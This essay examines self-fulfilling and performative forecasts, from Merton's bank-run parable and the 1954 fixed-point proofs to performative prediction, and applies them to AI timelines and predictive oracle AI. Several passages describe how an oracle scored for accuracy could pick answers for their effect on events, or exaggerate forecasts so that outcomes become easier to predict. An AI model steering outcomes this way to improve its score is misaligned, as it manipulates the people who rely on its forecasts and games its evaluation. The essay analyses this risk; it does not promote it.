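# Self-fulfilling forecasts of AI capability and the safety of predictive oracles

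## What a self-fulfilling forecast is

A self-fulfilling forecast is a prediction that helps to bring about what it predicts. The standard example is a rumour that a bank will fail, which leads depositors to withdraw their money and so causes the bank to fail. Social scientists have studied such predictions since the mid-twentieth century, and they have recently become a practical concern in artificial intelligence (AI). This is partly because many people now publish forecasts of when very capable systems will arrive, and partly because some researchers have proposed building AI systems that only make predictions.

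Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts think superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027, because AI is already speeding up research. A fund manager who reads this might move money into data centres, and the board of an AI company might conclude that its rivals are closer than it had thought and double its hiring. Both reactions would put more resources into AI, so superintelligent AI could arrive sooner than if the story had never run. A legislator who takes the date seriously might instead vote to restrict the training of large models, which could delay it. One news story may well have neither effect, but forecasts like it appear all the time. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that language models mostly drafted, remark that some models of AI progress "increasingly shape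 expectations and investment in AI". They say this to support a recommendation and don't present it as a measurement.

### The basic terms

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability, and the date depends heavily on the level chosen. In the 2023 survey of experts that Sarma and colleagues summarise, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

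An oracle AI, or oracle, is an AI system that only answers questions or makes predictions. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) presents oracles as a safety proposal, on the grounds that a system that forecasts but does not pursue goals of its own could be less dangerous and still useful.

A forecast is performative if publishing it changes the probability or the date of what it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if it moves the outcome towards the prediction, and self-defeating if it moves the outcome away. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives an everyday example of each. A video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip and displays it prominently, so the visitor clicks on it. A traffic service predicts that a road will be quiet, so drivers switch to it and fill it up.

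The reaction function f gives the probability f(p) that an event has after someone announces its probability as p. If announcing a 40% chance that a concert will sell out leads enough people to buy tickets that the chance rises to 50%, then f(0.4) = 0.5, and the announcement has made the forecast inaccurate. A forecast is self-consistent if it is still accurate after it is announced, meaning that f(p) = p. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point, and economists proved in the 1950s that one exists whenever f has no jumps.

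### Merton, Popper and their successors

The sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy". In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, a solvent bank that fails in 1932 because a false rumour of insolvency leads depositors to withdraw their money. His definition starts from a false "definition of the situation", meaning people's shared idea of what is going on. This false idea leads to new behaviour that "makes the originally false conception come true". The idea must be false at the outset, as it was in the parable, where the bank would have survived for many years without the rumour. Merton thought the pattern happens only in human affairs, since predictions of the return of Halley's comet do not influence its orbit. He mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", in a footnote but does not discuss it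 further.

In 1957 the philosopher Karl Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect". In the Greek myth, an oracle foretells that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and the attempts to escape the prophecy bring it about. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, lists Popper's term as another name for Merton's self-fulfilling prophecy. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, apply the term to any prediction that affects its own outcome. Their reading seems better, because a prediction's influence can hinder an event as well as help it happen.

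King and Mertens also take the process apart into four elements.

1. Somebody treats the prediction as credible. This is weaker than believing it. A prediction can pass because the predictor has a reputation, because other people are using it, or because it is the only one to hand.
2. Somebody employs the prediction, which may mean acting on it, planning around it or feeding it into another calculation.
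3. The thing predicted belongs to a system that is sensitive to such use.
4. The predicted outcome comes about, and does so because of that use.

The third element can take two forms. A teacher who hears that a pupil will do well may set harder exercises, so that the pupil learns more, or may simply mark the same work more kindly. King and Mertens call the system's sensitivity substantive when the pupil changes and interpretive when only the measurement does. An AI timeline could fulfil itself in either way. A forecast of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2028 might attract the money needed to build it. It might also make people more inclined to call whatever exists in 2028 AGI, which seems very possible because the term is so loose.

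King and Mertens drop Merton's requirement that the prediction start out false. Biggs softens it to "false or arbitrary", arguing that there is often no fact beforehand for the prediction to get wrong. If police attack an unruly crowd and the crowd fights back, it is hard to say whether the crowd was "really" peaceable, but it would have behaved differently if the police had believed something else about it. Biggs also adds a requirement that Merton had left implicit, which is that at least some of the people involved must think their belief merely reflected reality when it actually helped cause the outcome.

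Merton, Biggs, and King and Mertens all require the prediction to come true. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, shows why this requirement is a problem when chance affects the outcome. In his example, Smith leads Jones by nine votes among decided voters, and the only ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Without any broadcast prediction, Smith wins with a probability above 99.9%. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not planned to vote turn out for Jones, who now wins with a probability above 99.9%. The broadcast makes Jones's victory almost certain but does not guarantee it, so a definition that requires a guaranteed switch from false to true excludes this case. Kopec therefore calls a prediction weakly self-fulfilling if its publication raises the probability of the event. AI timelines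 need a definition of this kind, extended from probabilities to dates, because hardly any forecast about AI determines its outcome alone.

### Influence without fulfilment

A definition by direction allows a forecast to be self-fulfilling and wrong. That sounds like a contradiction, but an invented example shows that it is not. Suppose that with no forecast at all AI would reach some level of capability in 2034, and that any announced date pulls the real one three tenths of the way towards itself:

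arrival year = 2034 + 0.3 × (announced year − 2034)

Suppose AI would arrive in 2034 without a forecast, and a forecast moves that date 30% of the way toward the year it predicts. If an institute announces 2028, money and staff follow, and AI arrives in 2034 + 0.3 × (−6) = 2032.2. The forecast brings AI forward by 1.8 years but is still wrong by 4.2 years. Anyone who checks only whether it came true will count it as a failed prediction and miss its effect on the arrival date. If a more cautious institute announces 2040 instead, AI arrives in 2035.8, which is 1.8 years later than it would have without the forecast, and the forecast is again wrong by 4.2 years.

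The only announcement that comes true is 2034, and it doesn't change the arrival date. Every announcement that does change the date turns out wrong. This result depends on the 0.3. If the number were 1, every announced year would come true. If it were −0.3, forecasts would be self-defeating, and announcing 2028 would delay arrival to 2035.8. Determining the number for real timelines, or even its sign, requires evidence.

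The example also shows how the term "self-fulfilling" can mislead in the technical literature. Oesterheld and colleagues apply it to any fixed point, meaning any prediction that matches the expert's own beliefs given that the expert has made it. By that definition, the announcement of 2034 is self-fulfilling although it did not change the date, and the announcement of 2028 is not, although it moved the date by nearly two years. An accurate forecast of Halley's comet would also qualify. This does not affect the mathematics, but "self-consistent" is a safer name because the definition concerns accuracy after publication rather than influence.

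### Three hard cases

Some forecasts help bring about the outcome they predict, even though it would have happened anyway. Suppose an institute predicts that an AI system will pass a certain examination by the end of 2030. Investors pay for a data centre because of the prediction, and a system running there passes in time. If the investors had stayed away, a government would have paid for the same building, and the system would have passed in the same month. King and Mertens count this as a genuine self-fulfilling prophecy, of a type they call operative, and compare it to a carelessly managed bonfire that sets a forest alight just before lightning would have. Kopec does not count it as one, because the prediction played no crucial part in making itself true.

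If the test is whether publication changed the probability or the date, Kopec is right about this version, since neither changed. But this holds only if the government was certain to step in, and real substitutes are rarely certain. If the government had only a 70% chance of stepping in, and the investors' money made success certain, the forecast raised the probability of success from 70% to 100% and was self-fulfilling. King and Mertens are concerned instead with who is responsible for the outcome, and for that purpose it does matter who actually caused it.

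A forecast may also come true by a route unrelated to its publication. Suppose investors respond to the same prediction by funding one company, but a laboratory that never heard of the prediction passes the examination first, with a new algorithm. King and Mertens would not count the forecast as self-fulfilling, because the outcome did not come about through anyone's use of it. The definition by direction would count it, because the funding that followed publication raised the chance that somebody would pass by 2030, even though it played no part in the result. This is a drawback of defining the term by probabilities. It seems acceptable, because a forecaster deciding whether to publish can only know how publication changes the odds, not which laboratory will pass first.

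Harel (2026), in *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity*, describes a related case in which publishing the prediction matters but its content does not. A scientist predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear in some period. Editors with no opinion about the number think the prediction will interest readers, so they report on it and bring the total up to the predicted figure. Harel rules such cases out because nobody reacted to a belief that the prediction was true. The reaction function f is flat, since any other number would have drawn the same coverage, but its value differs from the total that would have occurred without a published prediction. The forecast is therefore performative, although it would be odd to credit the particular figure with any of the effect.

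A forecast can affect events even if nobody believes it. Suppose the heads of five AI companies all privately think a 2028 timeline is absurd, but each thinks the other four take it seriously and will spend accordingly. Each then spends more to avoid falling behind, and AI arrives earlier than it would have. Harel would exclude this case because he requires the people who react to believe the prediction. Biggs would probably exclude it too, since he sets aside conventions such as driving on the left, which drivers know they follow only because everyone else does. King and Mertens come closest to including it, because they require credibility rather than belief, and they say that one thing that can make a prediction credible is that others are relying on it. Even so, the five executives are relying less on the forecast than on a guess about what the others believe.

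The reaction function maps an announcement to an outcome, without reference to anyone's beliefs. Here the announcement moved the outcome towards 2028, so the forecast was self-fulfilling. Leaving beliefs out seems right for bank runs too. A depositor who knows the bank is sound but expects others to panic has good reason to withdraw their money, and that withdrawal does as much damage as any other.

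### Human forecasters and oracles

This applies whether the forecaster is a person or a machine. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) gives predictive accuracy as the goal of its scenario, so readers will judge it by what AI does in the following years, and what AI does may depend a little on who read the scenario. An oracle is in the same position if its designers reward it for accuracy, because people act on its answers before the designers score them against the results. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a certain bank will suffer a run. Readers consult the prediction before deciding whether to withdraw their money, so it plays the same role as the rumour in Merton's bank example.

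This can happen without any intent on the machine's part. In one experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeatedly played a game in which an AI predicted whether they would take one box or two. An AI that kept predicting two boxes became more accurate over the rounds because the players adapted to it, but an AI that kept predicting one box did not. The effect depended on what the AI predicted, and a laboratory game is very different from a capital market. But anyone who saw only the accuracy scores would have concluded that the two-box AI was getting better at prediction, when only the players had changed.

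An oracle would be steering events if it chose its answers partly for their effect on the world, not just for their accuracy. A human forecaster can do the same. Pundits with a reputation to protect and oracles with a score to maximise share the problem that people judge them by outcomes they helped to cause, and a correct forecast earns the same credit whether it came from foresight or influence.

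## When a public forecast can still be accurate

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a book arguing that economic forecasting was impossible in principle. He wrote that any widely accepted forecast "itself sets up reactions which doom it to failure" (quoted in Friedman's *Fortune Tellers*, 2014). If a forecaster tried to allow for the public's reaction, the corrected forecast would provoke a new reaction, and so on without end. Morgenstern compared the forecaster to Sherlock Holmes trying to work out where Professor Moriarty will go, while each knows the other is doing the same. He thought forecasting an economy was harder, because an economy has far more than two players.

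### The replies of 1954

An accurate public forecast can exist even if repeatedly correcting a forecast never produces it. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, showed that under fairly mild conditions at least one forecast comes true even after everyone has heard it.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private forecasts, which nobody else hears and which therefore change nothing, from public ones. Simon's subject shows why the two can differ. Polls can produce a bandwagon effect, where voters move to the candidate who is ahead, or an underdog effect, where they move to the one behind. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a candidate would get 55% of the vote if no newspaper published a poll, and that a bandwagon adds half a point for every point by which the published figure exceeds 50%:

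vote share = 55 + 0.5 × (published share − 50)

If a newspaper publishes its correct private forecast of 55%, the candidate gets 57.5% and the newspaper is wrong. If it publishes 60%, the candidate gets 60% and the newspaper is right, but only because it published a figure five points above its private forecast and so raised the candidate's vote share by five points.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner use a drawing to present Simon's argument that such a figure exists. In a square, a curve shows how the share a candidate gets depends on the share a newspaper publishes beforehand. The horizontal position is the published share, from 0 to 100%, and the height is the share the candidate then gets. Forecasts are accurate on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right, where the two are equal. At the left edge the newspaper publishes 0%, and the candidate can't get less than that, so the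 curve starts on or above the diagonal. At the right edge the newspaper publishes 100%, so the curve ends on or below the diagonal. If the curve stays inside the square and has no breaks, it must touch the diagonal somewhere.

A drawing no longer helps when the forecast contains several numbers, such as the shares of five parties. The general proof uses a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer: if a continuous rule sends each point of a solid, bounded shape, such as a ball, to a point of the same shape, it leaves at least one point where it was. If the points are possible forecasts and the rule gives the outcome of each, any unmoved point is an accurate public forecast.

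### What the proof assumes

A smooth reaction to forecasts guarantees that an accurate forecast exists only if outcomes lie in the same limited range as forecasts. If a company beat every published AI timeline by a year, its reaction would be smooth, but no published date would be accurate. A probability can't always end up a fixed amount below the forecast in this way, because it must stay between 0 and 1.

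The probability of the outcome also must not jump when the forecast changes slightly. Suppose a government has promised to halt large training runs if a certain institute puts the chance of some AI capability by 2030 at 50% or more. The capability has a 70% chance of arriving by then without the halt and a 20% chance with it. Any forecast under 50% is then too low and any forecast of 50% or more is too high, so no forecast is accurate.

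Critics have said that real reactions are usually discontinuous. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (Polakow, Gebbie and Flint, 2023) cites Richard Henshel for the view that continuous reaction functions misdescribe social life, so the theorem rarely applies. The physicist John Barrow, defending his book *Impossibility* in a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He is right that each vote is discrete, but if a million voters change their minds at slightly different published figures, the steps in the curve are tiny, and some forecast will be accurate to within a few votes. A probability can also vary smoothly even when every choice behind it is yes or no. The objection is stronger when one powerful actor, like the government above, responds to a threshold.

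Even then, only a downward jump, where a slightly higher forecast suddenly makes the event less likely, can rule out an accurate forecast. The curve starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, and an upward jump can't carry it from above to below. So if higher forecasts never lower the chance of the event, an accurate forecast exists however abruptly people react. Bank runs and investment booms mostly meet this condition. This result is a simple case of the Knaster–Tarski theorem, which requires monotonicity instead of continuity, as Heitzig (2026) notes in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*.

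A forecaster who randomises can partly get round those too. In the training-run example, the institute could announce 49.9% with probability 0.6 and 50% with probability 0.4. The capability would then arrive 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 20% = 50% of the time, which is almost exactly the average announcement. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomised forecasts can match outcomes on average however irregular the reaction, and that algorithms can find them efficiently. But the individual announcements can still be wrong, since the actual chance in this example is 70% when the institute announces 49.9% and 20% when it announces 50%.

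The proof also does not establish that anyone can find the accurate forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that they had shown correct public prediction is possible if correct private prediction is, but had not addressed whether private prediction is possible. *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions* (Rochberg, 1967) reprints this conclusion. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) adds that the forecaster must know how far people will believe the forecast. In the election example, if only half of the bandwagon voters trust the newspaper, each published point above 50% adds a quarter of a point, and the accurate figure drops from 60% to about 56.7%.

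Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied a richer model, a market economy under uncertainty. The paper found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved, unless the forecast draws on a very narrow class of data. The 1954 papers therefore refuted Morgenstern's claim that public forecasts must fail, but did not show that they generally succeed.

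### One bank, three accurate forecasts

The pencil may also cross the diagonal more than once. Oesterheld and colleagues give a curve for their example of the newspaper whose AI predicts a bank run. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the true probability of a run becomes

f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The last three factors multiply to zero when p is 0.1, 0.6 or 0.9, so f(p) = p at those values. The newspaper can therefore announce a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run and be exactly right. A run is slightly less likely than announced if the forecast is between 10% and 60%, and slightly more likely if it is between 60% and 90%.

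These forecasts differ in what happens when the newspaper gets them slightly wrong. The slope of the curve tells how many percentage points the true chance moves when the announced chance moves by one. At a self-consistent forecast only one term of the derivative survives, so the slopes are easy to compute:

- at 0.1, 1 − 1.5 × (−0.5) × (−0.8) = 0.4
- at 0.6, 1 − 1.5 × 0.5 × (−0.3) = 1.225
- at 0.9, 1 − 1.5 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.64

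Suppose the newspaper announces 11% instead of 10%. The true chance becomes about 10.4%, so publishing that figure as a correction brings the forecast closer to 10%. If the newspaper announces 61% instead of 60%, the true chance becomes about 61.2%, and the correction moves the forecast further from 60%. A self-consistent forecast is stable under republishing if the slope at that point is between −1 and 1, because each correction then shrinks a small error. At 60% the slope is about 1.2, so each correction enlarges the error.

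A newspaper that keeps publishing the chance its last announcement produced will therefore drift away from 60% unless it starts exactly there:

| First announcement | After 1 correction | After 5 | After 10 | After 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.538 | 0.454 | 0.223 | 0.104 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 0.65 | 0.660 | 0.721 | 0.827 | 0.887 |

Every starting point below 0.6 leads to 0.1, and every starting point above 0.6 leads to 0.9. Mathematicians call these two ranges basins of attraction. The first announcements in the table differ by ten points and both are close to accurate, but after fifteen corrections one newspaper reports that the bank is safe and the other that it will very probably fail.

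An accurate public forecast can exist even if repeatedly correcting and republishing a forecast never reaches it. With the reaction function f(p) = 1 − p, a forecast of 50% is accurate, and a forecaster can work that out before publishing anything. A forecaster who instead starts by publishing 30% gets 70%, corrects to 70%, gets 30%, and alternates between the two forever. The philosopher Roger Buck took Grunberg and Modigliani's theorem to be about this kind of republishing, and thought that correct public prediction was possible provided the sequence of corrected forecasts converged. Grunberg and Modigliani called this a tempting mistake in their reply, *Reflexive Prediction* (1965).

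### The same curve for an AI capability

Now let p be the published chance that, by the end of 2030, an AI system will be able to run a small company for a year without human help. Investors read the forecast, and the higher it is, the more they spend on AI. Nobody has measured the curve for this case, but suppose it is the one above.

Three institutes with the same data, the same models and the same understanding of investors could then publish 10%, 60% and 90%, and whichever one investors listened to would be right. If the same situation came up for many capabilities, an institute that always published 10% and one that always published 90% would both be perfectly calibrated, because the share of capabilities that arrived would match the forecast. Accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecast over another. But choosing 90% instead of 10% raises the chance of the capability by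 80 percentage points, which would matter a great deal to anyone who thinks the capability dangerous or badly wants it. An institute that expects to revise its forecast can rule out 60% because it is unstable, but both 10% and 90% remain.

On this curve, accuracy is a weak test even of forecasts that aren't self-consistent. Between 10% and 90%, the announced chance is never more than 5.4 percentage points from the true one. The gap is largest when the forecaster announces 30%, which produces a true chance of 24.6%. Telling those two apart with any confidence would take a few hundred comparable events. Forecasters of AI capabilities have far fewer, so almost any number in the range would look well calibrated.

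Economists ran into the same difficulty after they built Grunberg and Modigliani's idea into their models. Under the hypothesis of rational expectations, which John Muth proposed in 1961, people's forecasts do not differ systematically from what the economic theory predicts, so expectations have to be self-consistent. *The Origin and the Resolution of Nonuniqueness in Linear Rational Expectations* (2018) recounts how, by the late 1970s, economists had found that this requirement often did not determine a unique set of expectations. In the 1980s they studied "sunspot" equilibria, where an event with no economic importance can determine which of several outcomes occurs because everyone takes it as a cue. A published AI timeline could act as such a cue even if it contained no information.

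Heitzig considers having too many accurate answers a bigger problem for oracles than having none. In his example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her startup is to succeed, and her investors will read the answer. A forecast of 0.1, 0.8 or 0.9 would prove accurate once announced, though 0.8 only precariously. The oracle has to choose among them on grounds that her question did not supply, and its choice is a decision about her company. A human forecaster on the bank-run curve faces the same kind of choice, as does an oracle scored for accuracy, although the score may give the oracle its own reason to favour one answer.

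### How steep the reaction has to be

Several accurate forecasts can exist only if people react strongly. On the bank-run curve, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6 are both accurate, so the announced chance and the true chance both rise by 50 percentage points between them, and the average slope is 1. If the slope were below 1 everywhere, the curve could cross the diagonal only once, and there would be only one accurate forecast.

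A theorem by the mathematician Stefan Banach has a slightly stricter condition and a stronger result. Suppose that any change in the forecast changes the outcome, in either direction, by at most L times as much, where L is a fixed number below 1. Then there is exactly one self-consistent forecast, and republishing approaches it from any starting point. The earlier example of an announced date that pulls the arrival of AI towards itself meets this condition with L = 0.3. A forecaster who starts at 2028 and keeps republishing gets 2032.2, then about 2033.5, then 2033.8, approaching 2034. The bank-run curve fails the condition because its slope exceeds 1 from 0.3 to about 0.77. The slope peaks at only 1.245, but that is enough to produce three accurate forecasts.

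Whether the slope is positive depends on how people respond to what they expect others to do. Palacio-Vera calls those who do the same "trackers" and those who do the opposite "hermits". Drivers avoiding a traffic jam are hermits, so their curve slopes down and can cross the diagonal only once. Depositors in a bank run are trackers. Investors in AI could be either, since some buy because others are buying and some stay out of a crowded market.

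Second-guessing can make the slope much steeper. Rochberg imagines a president who predicts a sharp fall in the stock market. A share x of investors believe the prediction and sell. A share x of those also expect the first wave of selling to push prices down, a share x of those expect a further wave, and so on. If every level of reasoning counts equally, total selling is x + x² + x³ + … = x/(1 − x). At x = 0.2 this is 0.25, a little more than the direct effect. At x = 0.5 it is 1, and at x = 0.6 it is 1.5. The model is crude, and Rochberg concedes that nobody can sell the same stock twice, but it shows how a small gain in credibility can have a large effect when people try to anticipate each other's reactions.

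For AI, a slope above 1 would mean that raising the published chance of a capability from 50% to 60% raises the real chance by more than ten percentage points. One institute's report among dozens is unlikely to do that. A view shared by most investors and AI companies might, if money is what limits progress. If the obstacle is a missing idea or a shortage of electricity that money can't quickly fix, even a large increase in investment would barely change when the capability arrives, and the curve would stay fairly flat.

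Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that if an AI model reliably reported self-consistent forecasts, people could try to use it only where there is a single such forecast and it is desirable. One way to find those cases would be to check the slope, but this requires knowing how people would react to forecasts not yet published.

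## Stable predictions and lowest-error predictions

The results of the 1950s concern a single published number. Many predictions now come from statistical models that make thousands of them, one for each loan applicant or pupil, and whose owners refit them as results come in. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) founded the study of such models, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner later surveyed the field. In one of the paper's examples, a bank predicts which borrowers will default. If it charges risky-looking borrowers more interest, some of them default because of the extra cost, so the bank's predictions change the data it will later use to check them.

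A model of this kind can be best in two senses. It can fit the data it produces better than any other model would, which extends the idea of a self-consistent forecast. Or it can have the lowest error that any model could reach once people have reacted to it, which often requires a wrong prediction.

### The framework

A model's parameters, written θ, are the numbers that training adjusts. Ordinary machine learning assumes that cases come from one fixed distribution, whichever model is in use. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues replace this with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of cases when the model with parameters θ is in use. The map plays the same role for a population as the reaction function f does for one event. It also covers changes in people's characteristics, as when an applicant closes a credit card to look like a safer borrower.

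Their simplest example is a biased coin. Coins come in two kinds, marked X = 1 and X = −1. The model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the effect of the mark and ε is the strength of the feedback. Suppose μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.25. If the model predicts 50% for a coin marked 1, the coin lands heads 70% of the time, and each percentage point added to the prediction raises the true probability by a quarter of a point. Coins marked −1 are the mirror image, so we can follow only the first kind.

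The loss measures how badly a model does on one case. For the coin it is the squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, with heads as 1 and tails as 0. Write R(a, b) for the average loss of model a on the cases that come about when model b is in use. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on the cases it brings about itself:

PR(θ) = R(θ, θ)

A model s is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the cases that s brings about:

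R(s, s) ≤ R(θ, s) for every θ

A model m is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk:

R(m, m) ≤ R(θ, θ) for every θ

The two conditions differ only in the last symbol. The stability condition compares all models on the same data, while the optimality condition compares each model on the data it would produce.

For the coin, the best fit to the data that θ produces is 0.2 + 0.25θ. A stable model must equal its own best fit, so θ = 0.2/0.75 ≈ 0.267. The performative risk is 0.25 − 0.4θ + 0.5θ², which is lowest at θ = 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The stable model predicts a 76.7% chance of heads, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 90% when the true chance is 80%.

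An owner can check whether a model is stable by training a new one on current data and seeing whether it does better. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data never contradict them. Checking whether a model is optimal is much harder, because the answer depends on what would have happened under models nobody has used.

If the model is a single announced probability and the loss is squared error, performative stability is equivalent to self-consistency. The forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% on the bank-run curve are therefore all performatively stable. Calling 60% stable is awkward because it is unstable under republishing, but performative stability means only that a forecaster already announcing a probability has no reason to change it.

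### What retraining does

When a model's accuracy slips, the usual remedy is to retrain it on recent data. Suppose the owner of the coin model starts by predicting 50%. The coin lands heads 70% of the time, so the owner refits the model and predicts 70%. That raises the true chance to 75%. The next model predicts 75%, which raises the true chance to 76.25%, and the sequence approaches 76.7%. In each round the owner uses the current model, collects the cases that result, and picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on those cases:

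next θ = the θ that minimises R(θ, current θ)

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that this procedure reaches a unique stable model from any starting point if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the population, meaning that moving the parameters by one unit moves the distribution of cases by at most ε units. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how precisely a set of data determines the best model. The smoothness constant β limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a case or the parameters change. Each round of retraining reduces the distance to the stable model to at most εβ/γ of what it was before. For the coin, γ and β are both 2, so the fraction is 0.25, and the successive predictions of 70%, 75% and 76.25% are 6.7, 1.7 and 0.4 percentage points below the stable prediction. The proof uses Banach's theorem,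 as did the earlier argument that republishing converges when the reaction function is never too steep.

If the condition fails, retraining may never converge. In one counterexample, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least ½ and 1 whenever it is lower. The owner predicts 1 and gets 0, retrains the model to predict 0 and gets 1, and alternates forever. No stable model exists, and the lowest-error prediction is ½, which is off by ½ every time.

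Even when feedback is weak, retraining may never settle if the loss lacks curvature. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues give an example with a linear loss, where the slightest tilt in the data makes an extreme parameter the best choice. If the outcome leans even slightly towards the current parameter, and the loss is lower for parameters of the opposite sign, retraining jumps between 1 and −1 however small the feedback strength ε is. The model at 0 is stable, but retraining reaches it only if it starts there.

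Breaking the condition doesn't always cause such trouble. The bank-run curve also breaks it, but the only consequence is that the newspaper is no longer guaranteed a unique end point.

Retraining aims at stability, but an owner who wants low error cares about performative risk. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues proved that every stable model lies within a distance of

2Lε/γ

of every optimal one, where L is the most that the loss can change when a case changes by one unit. For the coin, if predictions must lie between 0 and 100%, this allows a distance of 0.25, and the actual distance is 0.4 − 0.267 = 0.133. So with weak feedback and a sharply curved loss, retraining ends up near the optimum without anyone having to model how people react. Otherwise it may not. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, showed that stable models can be far from optimal, and Perdomo notes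 that in one of their cases the stable model had the highest performative risk of all.

### Why a wrong prediction can have a lower error

The optimal coin model's prediction is off by ten percentage points, but its average error is lower than that of the stable model, whose prediction is exactly right. Squared error has two parts. One comes from chance. Even a forecaster who knows that heads has probability q has an average squared error of q(1 − q), which is largest at q = ½ and falls to zero as the result becomes certain. The other part is the squared gap between the predicted and true probabilities.

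| Predicted chance | True chance | Error from chance | Error from the gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 75% | 0.1875 | 0.0025 | 0.190 |
| 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.1789 | 0 | 0.179 |
| 90% | 80% | 0.1600 | 0.0100 | 0.170 |
| 100% | 82.5% | 0.1444 | 0.0306 | 0.175 |

Raising the prediction from 76.7% to 90% adds 0.010 to the error because the prediction no longer matches the share of coins that land heads. It also removes 0.019 because more coins land heads, which makes the results easier to predict. Beyond 90%, the growing gap between the prediction and the share of heads adds more error than the extra predictability removes.

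Some departure from the stable prediction almost always lowers the error. A small exaggeration adds error in proportion to its square and removes error in proportion to its size, so a small enough exaggeration removes more than it adds. The exceptions are a true chance of exactly 50% and a population that doesn't react to small changes in the prediction. When outcomes move against predictions, the best departure is toward 50%. With ε = −0.25, the stable model predicts 66%, while the optimal one predicts 63.3%, which makes the true chance 66.7%.

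On the bank-run curve the effect is much larger. Announcing 10% or 90% gives an average squared error of 0.09, and announcing 60% gives 0.24. The lowest error, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes its true chance 94.6%. The best low announcement, about 3%, gives a true chance of 8.2% and an error of 0.078. If the same curve described the chance of an AI capability by 2030, a forecaster who wanted only to minimise error would announce that the capability was certain to arrive. Its chance would then be about 95%, instead of 8% under the best low announcement, and the squared error would be only 0.024 lower.

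Checking calibration is one way to detect such a forecaster. In the coin example, only 80% of the flips for which the optimal model predicted a 90% chance of heads would come up heads. The stable model would therefore do better on a calibration check, although the optimal model would have the lower error.

### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Calibration is achievable in far more situations than the 2020 theorem covers. Perdomo starts from algorithms designed to forecast against a hostile opponent. In each round, the forecaster fixes a rule that turns the features of a case into a probability, and the opponent, who knows the rule, chooses the case and its outcome. Some algorithms still keep the average gap between forecasts and outcomes small in the long run, and can do so on many tests at once, such as among young borrowers and among low-income borrowers.

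People who react to a forecast are no harder to deal with than an opponent who is trying to make it fail. Perdomo therefore runs such an algorithm on real outcomes for n rounds and keeps all n rules. For each new case, the forecaster picks one of those past rules at random and announces what it gives. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average gap on each of K tests is then at most

Regret(n)/n + 4√((log K + log(1/δ))/n)

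where Regret(n) is the largest total gap that the opponent could force in n rounds. For good algorithms this total grows only as √n, so the whole bound shrinks as 1/√n, and a hundred times as many rounds make it ten times smaller. The reaction can jump as much as it likes. The theorem requires only that outcomes stay within a fixed range and that forecasts affect outcomes but not features.

For yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, Perdomo also proved that a forecaster who passes a suitable set of tests is performatively stable, but such a forecaster can still predict very poorly. In his counterexample there are no features, and announcing a probability p makes the true probability p + 0.01 if p is at most 0.5 and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Every announcement is therefore off by one percentage point. A forecaster who announces 50% half the time and very slightly more than 50% the rest of the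 time passes every test that varies smoothly with the forecast. The event then happens half the time, but the forecast barely changes and explains none of the variation in outcomes. Its average squared error is about 0.25, the same as from always announcing 50%. Announcing 0% would lower the true probability to 1% and the error to 0.01.

Perdomo concludes that a good predictor "needs to actively steer the data". This follows if low error is the goal, but the same example makes that goal look doubtful, because announcing 100% also has an error of 0.01 and brings about the opposite outcome.

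*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) extends the positive result to cases where predictions change features as well as outcomes. It uses "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss in the long run is no worse than that of the best single model in hindsight. If the owner picks at random among the models such an algorithm produces, the mixture is close to performatively stable, however the population reacts. The method also works when several predictors influence the same people, and when people's reactions depend on earlier models.

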